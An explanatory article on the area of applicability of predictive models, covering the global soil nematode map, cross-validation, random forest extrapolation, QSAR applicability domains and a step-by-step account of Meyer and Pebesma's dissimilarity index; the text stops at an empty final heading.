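# Area of applicability: estimating where a predictive model can be trusted beyond its training data

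## Why a model's reported error does not hold everywhere

The area of applicability (AOA) of a predictive model is the set of places, or more generally of inputs, that are similar enough to the model's training data for its measured error to hold there. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed the measure for environmental maps in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021). Makers of these maps sample hundreds or thousands of sites, train a model on the samples, and use it to predict values for the rest of a continent or the globe. The model returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the number does not indicate whether the input resembles that data.

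### The nematode map

In 2019, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues published a world map of how many nematodes, or tiny roundworms, live in the top 15 centimetres of soil (*Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*). They gathered counts from 6,759 soil samples and averaged those from the same square kilometre, which left 1,876 squares. For each square, they looked up 73 quantities that had been mapped globally, such as temperature, rainfall, soil acidity and the greenness of the vegetation. They trained a model on these squares and used it to predict nematode abundance in each of about 209 million land pixels, of which roughly one in 110,000 had a measurement.

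The measured pixels are spread unevenly over the land. As Meyer and Pebesma (2022) observe in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, the samples behind global ecological maps, including this one, are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those regions they cluster around places that researchers have studied intensely. An updated release of the nematode data, which van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2020) describe in *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition*, has 2,175 samples from temperate broadleaf forests and 11 from tropical dry forests. The map also gives values for Central Africa and north-east Asia, which Meyer and Pebesma point out contributed no training data.

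Van den Hoogen and colleagues checked how far they were extrapolating and found that about 85% of land pixels had values within the sampled range on at least 90% of the layers. They identified the Sahara and the Arabian Desert as the worst-covered regions and warned that their accuracy figure might be optimistic. They also mapped the model's uncertainty for each pixel. But they reported a single accuracy figure for the whole globe, so a reader interested in soil in central Africa has to decide whether it applies there.

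### Where the error figure comes from

The response is the quantity that a model predicts, here the number of nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil. The predictors are the model's inputs, here the 73 map layers. Each site is a point in predictor space, which has one axis for each predictor and therefore 73 dimensions here. Sites with similar climate, soil and vegetation lie close together in that space. The training data are the sites where researchers know both the predictors and the response.

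A common way to express a model's error is the root mean square error, or RMSE. With predictions $\hat y_i$ and true values $y_i$ at $n$ sites,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Three predictions that miss by 100, 200 and 600 nematodes have an RMSE of about 370. This is higher than the average miss of 300 because squaring gives the largest miss more weight. Many studies instead report R², which compares the squared errors with the spread of the response. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average everywhere.

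A model's error on its training data is a poor guide to its error elsewhere, because a flexible model can reproduce those data closely and still predict poorly on new data. The nematode model had an R² of 0.86 against the full set of observations but only 0.43 in cross-validation.

Cross-validation works by holding data back. The modeller divides the training points into groups called folds, usually ten, sets the first fold aside, trains on the other nine, and predicts the points in the first. Then the second fold sits out, and so on until every point has received a prediction from a model that did not have it for training. The estimate is the average loss over all these predictions:

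$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-i)}(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without the fold that contains point $i$, and $\ell$ is a measure of the miss. If $\ell$ is the squared error, the square root of the average is the cross-validated RMSE.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) consider the standard case, in which the training points are independent draws from some distribution and the new points come from the same one. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation average estimates the average error of models trained on many such datasets better than it estimates the error of the one model at hand. For maps, the assumption of a shared distribution is the larger problem. The nematode samples were not drawn at random from the Earth's land surface. When a sample from a densely sampled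 district is held out, its neighbours stay in the training folds, which makes the test easy. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a comparison by Ludwig and colleagues (2023) in which the R² for nematode abundance was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with folds that kept test points away from training points in space.

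Better folds give a more realistic average error, but an average can hide large differences between places. If a model has an RMSE of 300 on nine-tenths of the land and 2,000 on the remaining tenth, its overall RMSE is about 690, which describes neither part. And if every sample comes from the nine-tenths, no arrangement of folds can test the model on the other tenth. Linnenbrink and colleagues found this problem in a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value of every pixel. When the model had to predict a region separate from its training area, even the cross-validation methods designed for such transfers overestimated the map's accuracy.

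### What a random forest does beyond its data

The nematode model is a random forest, one of the most common choices for maps of this kind. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes how each tree is grown. The algorithm draws a random sample of the training points with replacement, then looks for a predictor and a threshold, such as annual rainfall of 800 millimetres, that split the points into two groups with the response as uniform as possible within each. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way, considering a random selection of the predictors as it goes. Each final group receives the average response of its training points. For a new site, each tree follows its splits to one final group and predicts that group's average, and the forest's prediction is the mean over all the trees.

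So every prediction is an average of training values. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write it as

$$\hat Y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,Y_i,\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)=1,$$

where the $Y_i$ are the training responses and the weights depend on where $x$ falls in each tree. Such an average can never exceed the largest training response or drop below the smallest. It also goes flat. Past the last threshold on a predictor there is nothing left to split, so if the hottest training site has a mean temperature of 30 °C, a site at 35 °C lands in the same groups as a site at 30 °C that is otherwise identical.

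Zhang and colleagues show the effect with simulated data in which the response rises by 10 for every unit of a predictor Z. They trained a forest on values of Z between 0 and 0.8 and tested it on values up to 1. The errors grew large above 0.8 because the prediction stays at the level for 0.8, which is 2 too low when Z is 1. The same effect appears in astronomy. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) uses a forest to predict a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. For the planet GJ 357 b, the predicted radius is constant for any stellar mass above 1.6 solar masses, including those beyond 2.8, where the training data end.

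A random forest's predictions level off outside the range of its training data. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), on a software package that imitates climate models, lists this as an advantage because averages of training outputs cannot reach absurd values. It also reports that a forest trained on an idealised climate model conserved water and energy automatically. Linear regression instead continues its slope indefinitely. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, stress that this requires strong assumptions about the relationship where data are too sparse to justify them. In both cases, the form of the model determines the prediction outside the data. The spread among a forest's trees also levels off, so prediction intervals derived from it give no warning that the forest is extrapolating.

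### Far places and new places

Central Africa is far from the nearest nematode sample on the ground, but it may not be far in predictor space. An African rainforest may have the same temperature, rainfall and soil as a sampled forest in the Amazon, which would make the two neighbours in predictor space despite the ocean between them. When van den Hoogen and colleagues compared the conditions in their samples with those of the whole land surface, they identified the Sahara, the Arabian Desert and the far north of Canada and Russia as outliers, but not Central Africa. Conditions in Central Africa could still be unlike those in the samples, because the check was designed to find places beyond the outer edge of the sampled conditions and could miss gaps inside that edge.

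Places near the training sites can also differ from them. If the training sites are all in lowlands, conditions a few kilometres away can fall outside the training data where the land climbs steeply. In one of their simulations, Meyer and Pebesma scattered 50 training points at random over Europe, and the areas least like the training data included the Alps, in the middle of the map. Nearby places do tend to have similar climates and soils, so distance on the ground is a fair but only a first guess at how much a place differs from the training data.

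An input can be new in three ways, which can be shown with just two predictors, temperature and annual rainfall. Suppose all training sites are either cool and wet (5 to 10 °C, 1,200 to 2,000 millimetres of rain a year) or hot and dry (20 to 28 °C, 100 to 400 millimetres).

Comparing a site at 33 °C and 300 millimetres with the highest training temperature shows that it is outside the observed range. The forest makes the same prediction for this site as it would if the temperature were 28 °C.

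A site at 26 °C with 1,800 millimetres of rainfall passes that check because both values are ordinary, but no training site combines them. Some trees will separate the two groups of training sites by temperature and put the new site with the hot, dry ones, while others will use rainfall and put it with the cool, wet ones. The forest averages their predictions, but the response at a hot, wet site need not fall between those at hot, dry and cool, wet sites.

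The last case is a site at 15 °C with 800 millimetres, which falls in a gap between training sites. A prediction there may be wrong even though it is an interpolation. The algorithm places its thresholds midway between neighbouring training points, so the forest's prediction jumps from one level to the other near the middle of the gap. There are no training data in the gap to indicate whether the true response also jumps there, rises smoothly, or peaks.

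With two predictors one can draw a plot and see all this. With 73, nobody can.

### When the inputs change and when the relationship changes

Statisticians distinguish two ways new data can differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes but their relation to the response does not. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same predictor values go with a different response.

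Corn in Iowa has gone through both covariate shift and concept shift. Zhang and colleagues forecast county yields from weather and soil, using earlier years as training data. For 2015, their random forest's RMSE was a little more than 10% higher than that of plain linear regression. They do not use the two terms, but their account of why the forest did poorly fits them well. Some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, which is covariate shift provided that corn responds to heat and drought as it did before. Meanwhile, better seed and farming kept raising yields, so the same soil and weather produced more corn than a decade earlier, which is concept shift.

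Covariate shift can change a model's average error just by making rare conditions common, even if no input is new. It also makes inputs outside the training data more likely, as Buriticá and Engelke note, and measuring distance in predictor space can detect those. Such distances cannot detect concept shift. If soil and weather are the predictors, a county where both are the same in two different years occupies the same point in predictor space both times, even if the seed has changed.

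Whether a change is hidden or visible depends on which predictors the modeller includes. If the corn model included the calendar year, every future year would lie outside the observed range, and the hidden change would become visible. Maps have the same weakness. If the predictors omit an important driver of the response, a distant region can resemble the training data even though, as Linnenbrink and colleagues caution, different relationships apply there.

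### The definition

Mapmakers already leave out some places by judgement. Global maps often mask Antarctica, and Meyer and Pebesma suggest this is probably because experts can see that the model does not apply there, though the stated reason for the nematode map was that several predictor layers barely cover the continent. A model trained in lowlands just as obviously does not apply to high mountains. But even experts find it hard to spot combinations of predictors that are missing from the training data, which is the argument for computing the boundary of where a model applies.

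Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint of *Predicting into Unknown Space?* defined the AOA only as the area for which the cross-validation error applies on average. The published paper defines it as "the area where we enabled the model to learn about relationships" from the training data, and where the performance estimated by cross-validation holds. The first part of this definition means that the training data included points similar enough to the location in question. Meyer and Pebesma present the second part, about error, as a consequence of the first.

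Inside the area of applicability (AOA), a model's average error should be comparable to its cross-validated error, which may itself be large. A model with an R² of 0.19 still has an AOA, and its predictions there should be of about that quality. Individual predictions inside the AOA can be far off, and some outside it will be right by chance. The error estimate also depends on the relationship between the predictors and the outcome staying the same as in the training data. An Iowa county in 2015 could have familiar soil and unremarkable weather, yet that relationship could have changed.

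## Other ways to draw the boundary: ranges, hulls, leverage and density

Chemists named this kind of region before mapmakers did, calling it a model's applicability domain. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a molecule's behavior, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. These numbers are the model's predictors, and its applicability domain is the part of predictor space where its predictions are reliable.

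In chemicals regulation, the domain is an official requirement. The OECD (2004) lists five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR model when regulators consider it, including "a defined domain of applicability". According to an explanatory note, this is because QSAR models simplify, so each is reliable only for certain chemical structures, properties and mechanisms of action. REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, allows QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, partly to reduce animal testing, so there may be no experiment to reveal a bad prediction for a molecule outside the domain.

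The OECD did not prescribe a method for finding the domain and recommended further work on the problem. The OECD (2023) kept the requirement to define a domain in its checklist for assessing models, but chemists have not settled on one method. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that about 37% of the models it covered, all of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, had no explicitly defined domain.

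Two small data sets show how the methods differ. Each has two predictors and 50 training points. In the first, the ring, the points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the new point is at the empty centre. In the second, the cloud, each predictor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and runs from about −2 to 2. The predictors have a correlation of 0.9, so the points form a narrow diagonal band. The new point is at (1.5, −1.5), high on one predictor and low on the other, which is an unusual combination like the hot site with heavy rainfall in the earlier climate example. Neither new point has any training data nearby.

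### Ranges and hulls

The simplest domain is a bounding box. A new point $x$ is inside if, for every predictor $j$,

$$\min_i x_{ij}\le x_j\le \max_i x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of predictor $j$ at training point $i$. The range check for the nematode map was a looser version of this rule. Both new points are inside the box, since each of their values is ordinary by itself.

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes a variant that first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to rotate the axes to the directions in which the training data vary most. For the cloud, the rotated box is long along the diagonal and narrow across it, so (1.5, −1.5) falls outside. The centre of the ring still falls inside.

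A convex hull fits more tightly. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points, like a rubber band around pins on a board. A point is inside if it is a weighted average of training points:

$$x=\sum_i \lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The hull of the cloud excludes (1.5, −1.5). The hull of the ring is the whole disc, including its empty middle. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example against the method. Hulls also become hard to compute as the number of predictors grows.

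### Distance from the centre

Another approach is to measure how far a new point is from the middle of the training data. Ordinary distance works poorly for the cloud: (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 2.1 from the middle, although only (1.5, 1.5) fits the pattern. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training points and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each predictor varies and how strongly the predictors vary together. With a single predictor, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In the cloud, $D$ is 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5) and 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5).

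QSAR modellers often use a close relative, leverage. Let $X$ be the table of training data with one row per molecule, one column per predictor and a column of ones for the intercept. In linear regression, the hat matrix $H=X(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}$ turns the observed responses into the fitted ones. Its diagonal entries are the leverages of the training points, and they measure how strongly each observation pulls on its own fitted value. The same formula gives the leverage of a new point:

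$$h(x)=x^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}x=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{D(x)^2}{n-1}.$$

The average leverage of the training points is $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of training points. The usual warning value is three times that average. For a model with two predictors and an intercept, trained on 50 points, the warning value is 0.18. The point (1.5, 1.5) has a leverage of 0.07, which is below the warning value, and (1.5, −1.5) has a leverage of 0.94, which is far above it.

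Leverage fails on the ring of training points because the empty centre has the lowest possible value, 0.02, while the training points have 0.06. Outside the ring, leverage does not reach the warning value until twice the ring's radius. Modellers sometimes combine leverage with a bounding box, as in *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which covers a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The box would catch points far outside the ring, but the centre would still pass both checks.

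### MESS and ExDet in ecology

Ecologists met the same problem when they modelled where species can live. They train a model on the climate where a species occurs and then apply it to another continent or a future climate. Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced a score for such cases, the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS. For each predictor $j$, let $f_j$ be the percentage of training points with a lower value than the new point. The similarity for that predictor is

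$$s_j=\begin{cases}100\,\dfrac{x_j-\min_j}{\max_j-\min_j} & f_j=0\\[2mm] 2f_j & 0<f_j\le 50\\[1mm] 2(100-f_j) & 50<f_j<100\\[1mm] 100\,\dfrac{\max_j-x_j}{\max_j-\min_j} & f_j=100\end{cases}$$

and MESS is the smallest $s_j$. A value in the middle of the training data scores 100, one near the edge scores close to 0, and one outside the range is negative. If training temperatures run from 5 to 28 °C, a site at 33 °C scores −22. Because the worst predictor alone determines the score, a map can also show which predictor that is.

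Elith and colleagues applied MESS to the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since its introduction in 1935. They had 1,183 presence records, 451 absence records and eight climate predictors. All their predictions required some extrapolation, and those for a future 2.8 to 5.4 °C warmer required the most. Models that produced similar maps for the current climate produced widely different ones for that future. The researchers also compared the maps with those from a separate model built from the toad's physiology. Cross-validation on current data did not help identify which models would best match the physiological model's future predictions. If anything, models with better cross-validation scores matched them slightly less well.

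MESS assesses each predictor separately, so it misses the same cases as a bounding box. The point (1.5, −1.5) scores roughly 13, as does (1.5, 1.5), and the centre of the ring scores close to the maximum of 100. Elith and colleagues warn that MESS does not detect changes in the correlations between predictors.

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, developed a tool, ExDet, to close part of this gap. It first checks the ranges. If any value is out of range, ExDet adds up the excesses over all predictors, whereas MESS keeps only the largest. A site slightly too hot, too dry and too sunny therefore gets a worse score than one that is only too hot. For points within every range, ExDet compares the squared Mahalanobis distance with the largest one in the training data:

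$$\mathrm{NT2}(x)=\frac{D(x)^2}{\max_i D(x_i)^2}.$$

An NT2 value above 1 means an unfamiliar combination, according to the manual for *r.exdet*, the version of the tool for the GRASS mapping software. If the most extreme training point has a squared distance of 9, then the point (1.5, −1.5) has an NT2 of 5.

Such combinations can be common. Mesgaran and colleagues modelled an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*, and compared the model's training data with conditions around the world. Of the 10,785 points that would pass a range check on every predictor, 6,617 had unfamiliar combinations. But ExDet gives the centre of the ring an NT2 of 0, the best possible score, because NT2 uses only the mean and covariance matrix of the training data, which cannot show that the centre is empty.

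### Distance to the neighbours

Finding a hole in the training data requires comparing the new point with individual training points. The classical k-nearest-neighbour method calculates the new point's average distance to its $k$ closest training points and flags the point if that average exceeds a limit, such as the 95th percentile of the same average among the training points. A drawback is that the same limit applies in both crowded and sparse regions.

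Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, give each training point its own limit instead. They calculate every training point's average distance $\bar d_i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. From the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of these averages, they obtain a reference distance,

$$r=Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

The limit $t_i$ for training point $i$ is its average distance to all the training points within $r$ of it. A new point is inside the domain if its distance to at least one training point is no greater than that training point's limit. The number of training points for which this holds roughly indicates how reliable the prediction is.

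On the ring with $k=4$, every training point has the same average distance, 0.19, so $r$ is also 0.19. Each training point has only two neighbours within that distance, both 0.13 away, so every training point's limit is 0.13. The centre is 1 away from every training point, so the method places it outside, along with (1.5, −1.5).

A training point with no neighbours within $r$ receives the smallest limit in the data set, so a new point has to be very close to it to count as inside the boundary. In an example with 48 clustered points and two distant ones, each outlier got a limit of 0.42.

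Sahigara and colleagues compared their method with older ones on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in fish, using 378 training compounds and 95 test compounds. The table shows how many test compounds some of the methods excluded and how well the model predicted the rest, measured by Q², a version of R² for new data. It also shows which methods flag the two new points in the ring and the cloud.

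| Method | Flags centre of ring | Flags (1.5, −1.5) in cloud | Test compounds excluded | Q² for the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No domain | no | no | 0 | 0.797 |
| Bounding box | no | no | 0 | 0.797 |
| Bounding box after PCA | no | yes | 2 | 0.804 |
| Convex hull | no | yes | 22 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis distance from centre | no | yes | 6 | 0.791 |
| Classical nearest neighbours, k = 5 | yes | yes | 8 | 0.797 |
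| Separate limits, k = 15 | yes | yes | 4 | 0.803 |
| Gaussian density, optimised width | yes | yes | 29 | 0.831 |

The differences in Q² are small, and Q² became slightly worse after the convex hull excluded 22 compounds. Six test compounds had especially large errors. The method with separate limits excluded just one of them, while the density method excluded four but removed almost a third of the test set in total. This was not a demanding test of any domain method, because the original modellers had split the compounds at random and most test compounds probably resembled some training compound.

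### Neighbours that the model gets wrong

A new molecule can have many close neighbours and still get a bad prediction, because the model may be wrong about the whole neighbourhood. Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, therefore adjust the limits of Sahigara and colleagues according to how well the model does at each training point. They train an ensemble, a set of models that each see a different sample of the data, and multiply the limit $t_i$ by

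$$W_i=(1-s_i)\times a_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions for compound $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of those predictions that are correct. With a standard deviation of 0.70 and 35% correct predictions, $W_i$ is 0.105, so the limit shrinks by 89.5%. They call the result the reliability-density neighbourhood.

The share of correct predictions matters because models can agree and all be wrong. For the drug pemirolast, the ensemble's predictions were almost identical and consistently wrong. A domain based on the spread of predictions would have rated the pemirolast prediction as very reliable. The reliability-density neighbourhood did not include pemirolast until it had widened to cover about 70% of the data.

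Aniceto and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks. They scored each domain on whether accuracy fell steadily as the domain widened, and whether it fell the same way in two separate test sets. Lower scores are better. For predicting which chemicals cause mutations, their method scored 1.29, against 1.92 for the ensemble's spread alone and 4.48 for the method of Sahigara and colleagues. It also scored best on inhibition of a group of liver enzymes. On the third task, which they had used to develop the method, the spread alone did better, at 2.79 against 4.40. They also designed the scoring formula themselves, so the results favour the method but aren't conclusive.

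They found another reason to doubt range checks. In their development task, they recorded the range of training values along each branch of a decision tree. The model correctly predicted 72.6% of the 62 test compounds outside these ranges and 67.7% of those inside.

### Density

Schultz and colleagues, who work on materials science, replace distance with density. They rescale all predictors to the same spread and place a small dome, or kernel, over each training point. The dome falls to zero at a fixed distance, the bandwidth. The sum of the domes is the kernel density estimate, $\mathrm{KDE}(x)$, which they turn into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

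$$d(x)=1-\frac{\mathrm{KDE}(x)}{\max_i \mathrm{KDE}(x_i)}.$$

The dissimilarity is 0 at the most crowded training point and 1 where no dome reaches. It is 1 at the centre of the ring as long as the bandwidth is smaller than the ring's radius. Wider domes would reach the centre and lower its dissimilarity below 1.

To test the measure, Schultz and colleagues used four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, with four types of model, including random forests. They held out whole clusters of similar points, which made the test data much less like the training data than a random split would. Because there is no independent standard for which points are in a model's domain, they created labels from the model's errors. In one version, a test point was in-domain if the prediction missed by less than the response's average deviation from its mean, which is roughly the error of always guessing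 the mean. They then looked for the cutoff on $d$ that best reproduced the labels, as measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted points that are in-domain) and recall (the share of in-domain points that the cutoff accepts).

F1 exceeded 0.7 for 18 of the 20 combinations of data and model, but accepting every point can also give an F1 that high. With a random forest on superconductors, 62% of test points were in-domain, and the best cutoff had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.77, the same as accepting every point. The same thing happened in seven of the 20 combinations. The measure did much better for a random forest on diffusion data, which describe how atoms move through materials. There, 57% of all test points were in-domain, compared with 96% of the accepted ones, and the cutoff kept 89% of all in-domain points.

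When Schultz and colleagues grouped test points with similar $d$ and labelled each group by its RMSE, 16 of the 20 combinations gave a perfect separation. They caution that this partly reflects the grouping, and that choosing the best cutoff afterwards can overfit. Labels based on the quality of the models' own uncertainty estimates were harder to reproduce, with F1 above 0.7 in 11 of 20 cases. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to models of 33 materials properties, so that each new prediction is labelled in or out of domain.

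For the random forest on diffusion data, the best cutoff was $d=1$, so a point was in-domain if its density was above zero. Because each kernel has limited width, the density is above zero exactly when at least one training point lies within the bandwidth. So in its most convincing case, the density method amounts to a limit on the distance to the nearest training point.

### What the nearest training point leaves out

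The distance to the nearest training point is large both in the hole in the ring and at the odd combination in the cloud. A boundary based on this distance needs no assumption about the shape of the data, and it can enclose several separate clusters without including the space between them. Meyer and Pebesma base their dissimilarity index on this distance.

But plain distance relies on a single neighbour. Schultz and colleagues object that it treats a point near one outlier almost the same as a point near many training points. Density accounts for the number of neighbours, as does the local point density that later work adds to the AOA. It is less clear how much density helps. Aniceto and colleagues found that it scored worst in all three of their tasks, although they measured it along only one axis, which discards most of the structure in the data. Schultz and colleagues also warn that their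 density estimate may become uninformative when there are very many predictors.

Distance also doesn't depend on the responses, so a neighbour that the model predicts badly counts as much as one it predicts well. A separate check can catch some of what the predictors omit. *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data*, for example, combines nearest neighbours with a test of whether every small fragment of a new molecule also occurs in at least one training molecule.

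Finally, the result depends on which predictors are used to calculate the distance. Aniceto and colleagues first tried the predictors from their classification model. Even the smallest domain covered 91.8% of the validation compounds, and accuracy inside it was 68.5%, slightly below the 69.1% for all validation compounds. They got a more useful ordering with 20 predictors selected for how well they separate the two classes among similar compounds. Rescaling all predictors to the same spread does not solve this problem, because a predictor unrelated to the response then counts as much as one that strongly affects it. The dissimilarity index instead weights each predictor by its importance in the trained model.

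## The dissimilarity index, step by step

Meyer and Pebesma calculate the dissimilarity index (DI) from the predictor values of the training points and the new points, plus one importance score per predictor. The responses affect the DI only through these scores.

### The computation

Temperature comes in degrees and rainfall in millimetres, so in raw units an ordinary difference in rainfall would swamp a large difference in temperature. The first step therefore standardises each predictor:

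$$x^{s}_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar x_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of predictor $j$ at point $i$, and $\bar x_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that predictor over the training points. New points go through the same formula with the same training mean and standard deviation. A predictor that has the same value at every training point has a standard deviation of zero and cannot go through this step at all, so the modeller has to drop it, even if it varies a great deal among the new points.

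The second step multiplies each standardised value by the importance $w_j$ of its predictor:

$$x^{sw}_{ij}=w_j\,x^{s}_{ij}.$$

The distance between two points $a$ and $b$ is then the ordinary Euclidean distance over all $p$ predictors:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(x^{sw}_{aj}-x^{sw}_{bj}\right)^2}.$$

For a new point $k$, the distance that matters is the one to the nearest training point,

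$$d_k=\min_i\, d(k,i).$$

The formula in the published paper uses "arg min", which strictly identifies the nearest training point instead of giving the distance to it. The text and the software make clear that Meyer and Pebesma mean the minimum distance.

The last step divides by the mean distance $\bar d$ between all pairs of the $n$ training points:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d},\qquad \bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<l}d(i,l).$$

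A DI of 0 means some training point matches the new point on every predictor with a nonzero weight. A DI above 1 means the distance from the new point to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points. The index has no upper limit. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulation of Europe with 50 randomly placed training points, it ranged from 0 to 2.89 and averaged 0.25.

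Dividing by $\bar d$ makes the number easier to read but doesn't change which points fall inside the AOA, because the threshold is divided by $\bar d$ too. It also makes DI values hard to compare between data sets. Suppose the training points form two tight clusters and a new point lies halfway between them. If the clusters are equally large, about half of all training pairs have one point in each cluster, so $\bar d$ is about half the distance between the clusters and the new point has a DI of 1. If one cluster holds 90% of the points, only 18% of pairs have one point in each cluster, and the same new point has a DI of 2.8.

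### An example with four training sites

Four training sites combine a mean temperature of 5 or 15 °C with 400 or 800 millimetres of rain a year. Across these sites, the means are 10 °C and 600 millimetres and the standard deviations are 5 °C and 200 millimetres, so every standardised training value is 1 or −1. In this example, temperature has an importance of 1.5 in the model and rainfall has an importance of 2. The table also includes two new sites, one hotter and one wetter than any training site.

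| Site | Temperature | Rainfall | Standardised | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site A | 5 °C | 400 mm | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −2) |
| Training site B | 5 °C | 800 mm | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 2) |
| Training site C | 15 °C | 400 mm | (1, −1) | (1.5, −2) |
| Training site D | 15 °C | 800 mm | (1, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| Hot site | 25 °C | 800 mm | (3, 1) | (4.5, 2) |
| Wet site | 15 °C | 1,200 mm | (1, 3) | (1.5, 6) |

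Training sites that differ only in temperature are 3 apart, those that differ only in rainfall are 4 apart, and those that differ in both are 5 apart. There are two pairs of each kind, so the mean distance is 4.

D is the nearest training site to both new sites. The hot site is 3 away from it, so its DI is 3/4 = 0.75. The wet site is 4 away, so its DI is 1.0. Both differ from D by two standard deviations on a single predictor, and the wet site has the higher DI only because the model relies more on rainfall. Without the weights, both would be 2 away from D and the mean distance would be 2.28, so both would have a DI of 0.88. Whether either site is inside the AOA depends on the threshold from cross-validation.

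(Statistical software often calculates the standard deviation with $n-1$ instead of $n$, which would turn the standardised values into ±0.87. All distances shrink by the same factor, so the DI stays the same.)

### Permutation importance

Meyer and Pebesma took their weights from permutation importance. The modeller first records the trained model's error, then shuffles the values of one predictor among the sites. Each site keeps its rainfall, say, but gets the temperature of some other site. The same model predicts again without retraining, and the importance of temperature is the increase in the mean squared error:

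$$w_j=\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{with predictor } j \text{ shuffled}}-\mathrm{MSE}.$$

Shuffling temperature ruins the predictions of a model that relies heavily on it, but changes nothing if the model never uses it. Shuffling a useless predictor can lower the error slightly by chance, which gives that predictor a negative score. *R/trainDI.R*, a 2024 source file from Meyer's package CAST, sets negative scores to zero, so these predictors do not affect the distance.

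The DI depends only on the ratios between the weights. Doubling every weight doubles both $d_k$ and $\bar d$ and leaves the DI unchanged. The modeller can therefore measure the effect of a shuffle as either a rise in mean squared error or a fall in R² and get the same DI, since on the same data one is a constant multiple of the other.

Other conversions do change the ratios. In the simulation of Europe, the importances ranged from 1.5 to 12. The response and the forest's predictions both lay between 0 and 1, so shuffling a predictor could not have raised the mean squared error by more than 1. Scores this large are consistent with the default setting of the random forest software that Meyer and Pebesma used, which divides each increase by its standard error. This division gives a predictor with a small effect that is steady from tree to tree more weight than its raw effect would.

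It is also unclear why this measure of importance is the right multiplier for a distance. Consider a linear model that has learned the true relationship. If a standardised predictor has the coefficient $\beta$, shuffling it adds about $2\beta^2$ to the mean squared error. Predictors with coefficients of 1 and 3 therefore have importances of 2 and 18. A step of one standard deviation along the second predictor changes the prediction three times as much as the same step along the first, but it counts nine times as much in the distance. One could argue equally well for a weight ratio of three. Meyer and Pebesma concede that weighting "lacks a formal statistical argument".

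### The case for weighting anyway

Their reply is that weighting eases the problems that come with many predictors. As the number of predictors grows, the distances between points become more and more alike, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. For $p$ independent, normally distributed predictors, the squared distance between two random points has a mean of $2p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8p}$, so its relative spread is $\sqrt{2/p}$. That is 100% for two predictors but only 17% for 73, the number behind the nematode map. The nearest training point is then not much nearer than an average one, and even a site with perfectly ordinary conditions gets a fairly high DI. (Real predictors are correlated, which softens the effect.)

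If 3 of the 73 predictors have an importance of 10 and the other 70 have an importance of 1, the relative spread rises to 66%, about the same as with four or five equally weighted predictors. The three strong predictors largely determine the distance, and the nearest training point is again clearly nearer than the rest.

Weighting also keeps differences in predictors that the model ignores from making a new point look wrongly dissimilar to the training data. It helped in the one simulation where Meyer and Pebesma compared the weighted and unweighted versions of the index with the true error.

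### How the weights can mislead

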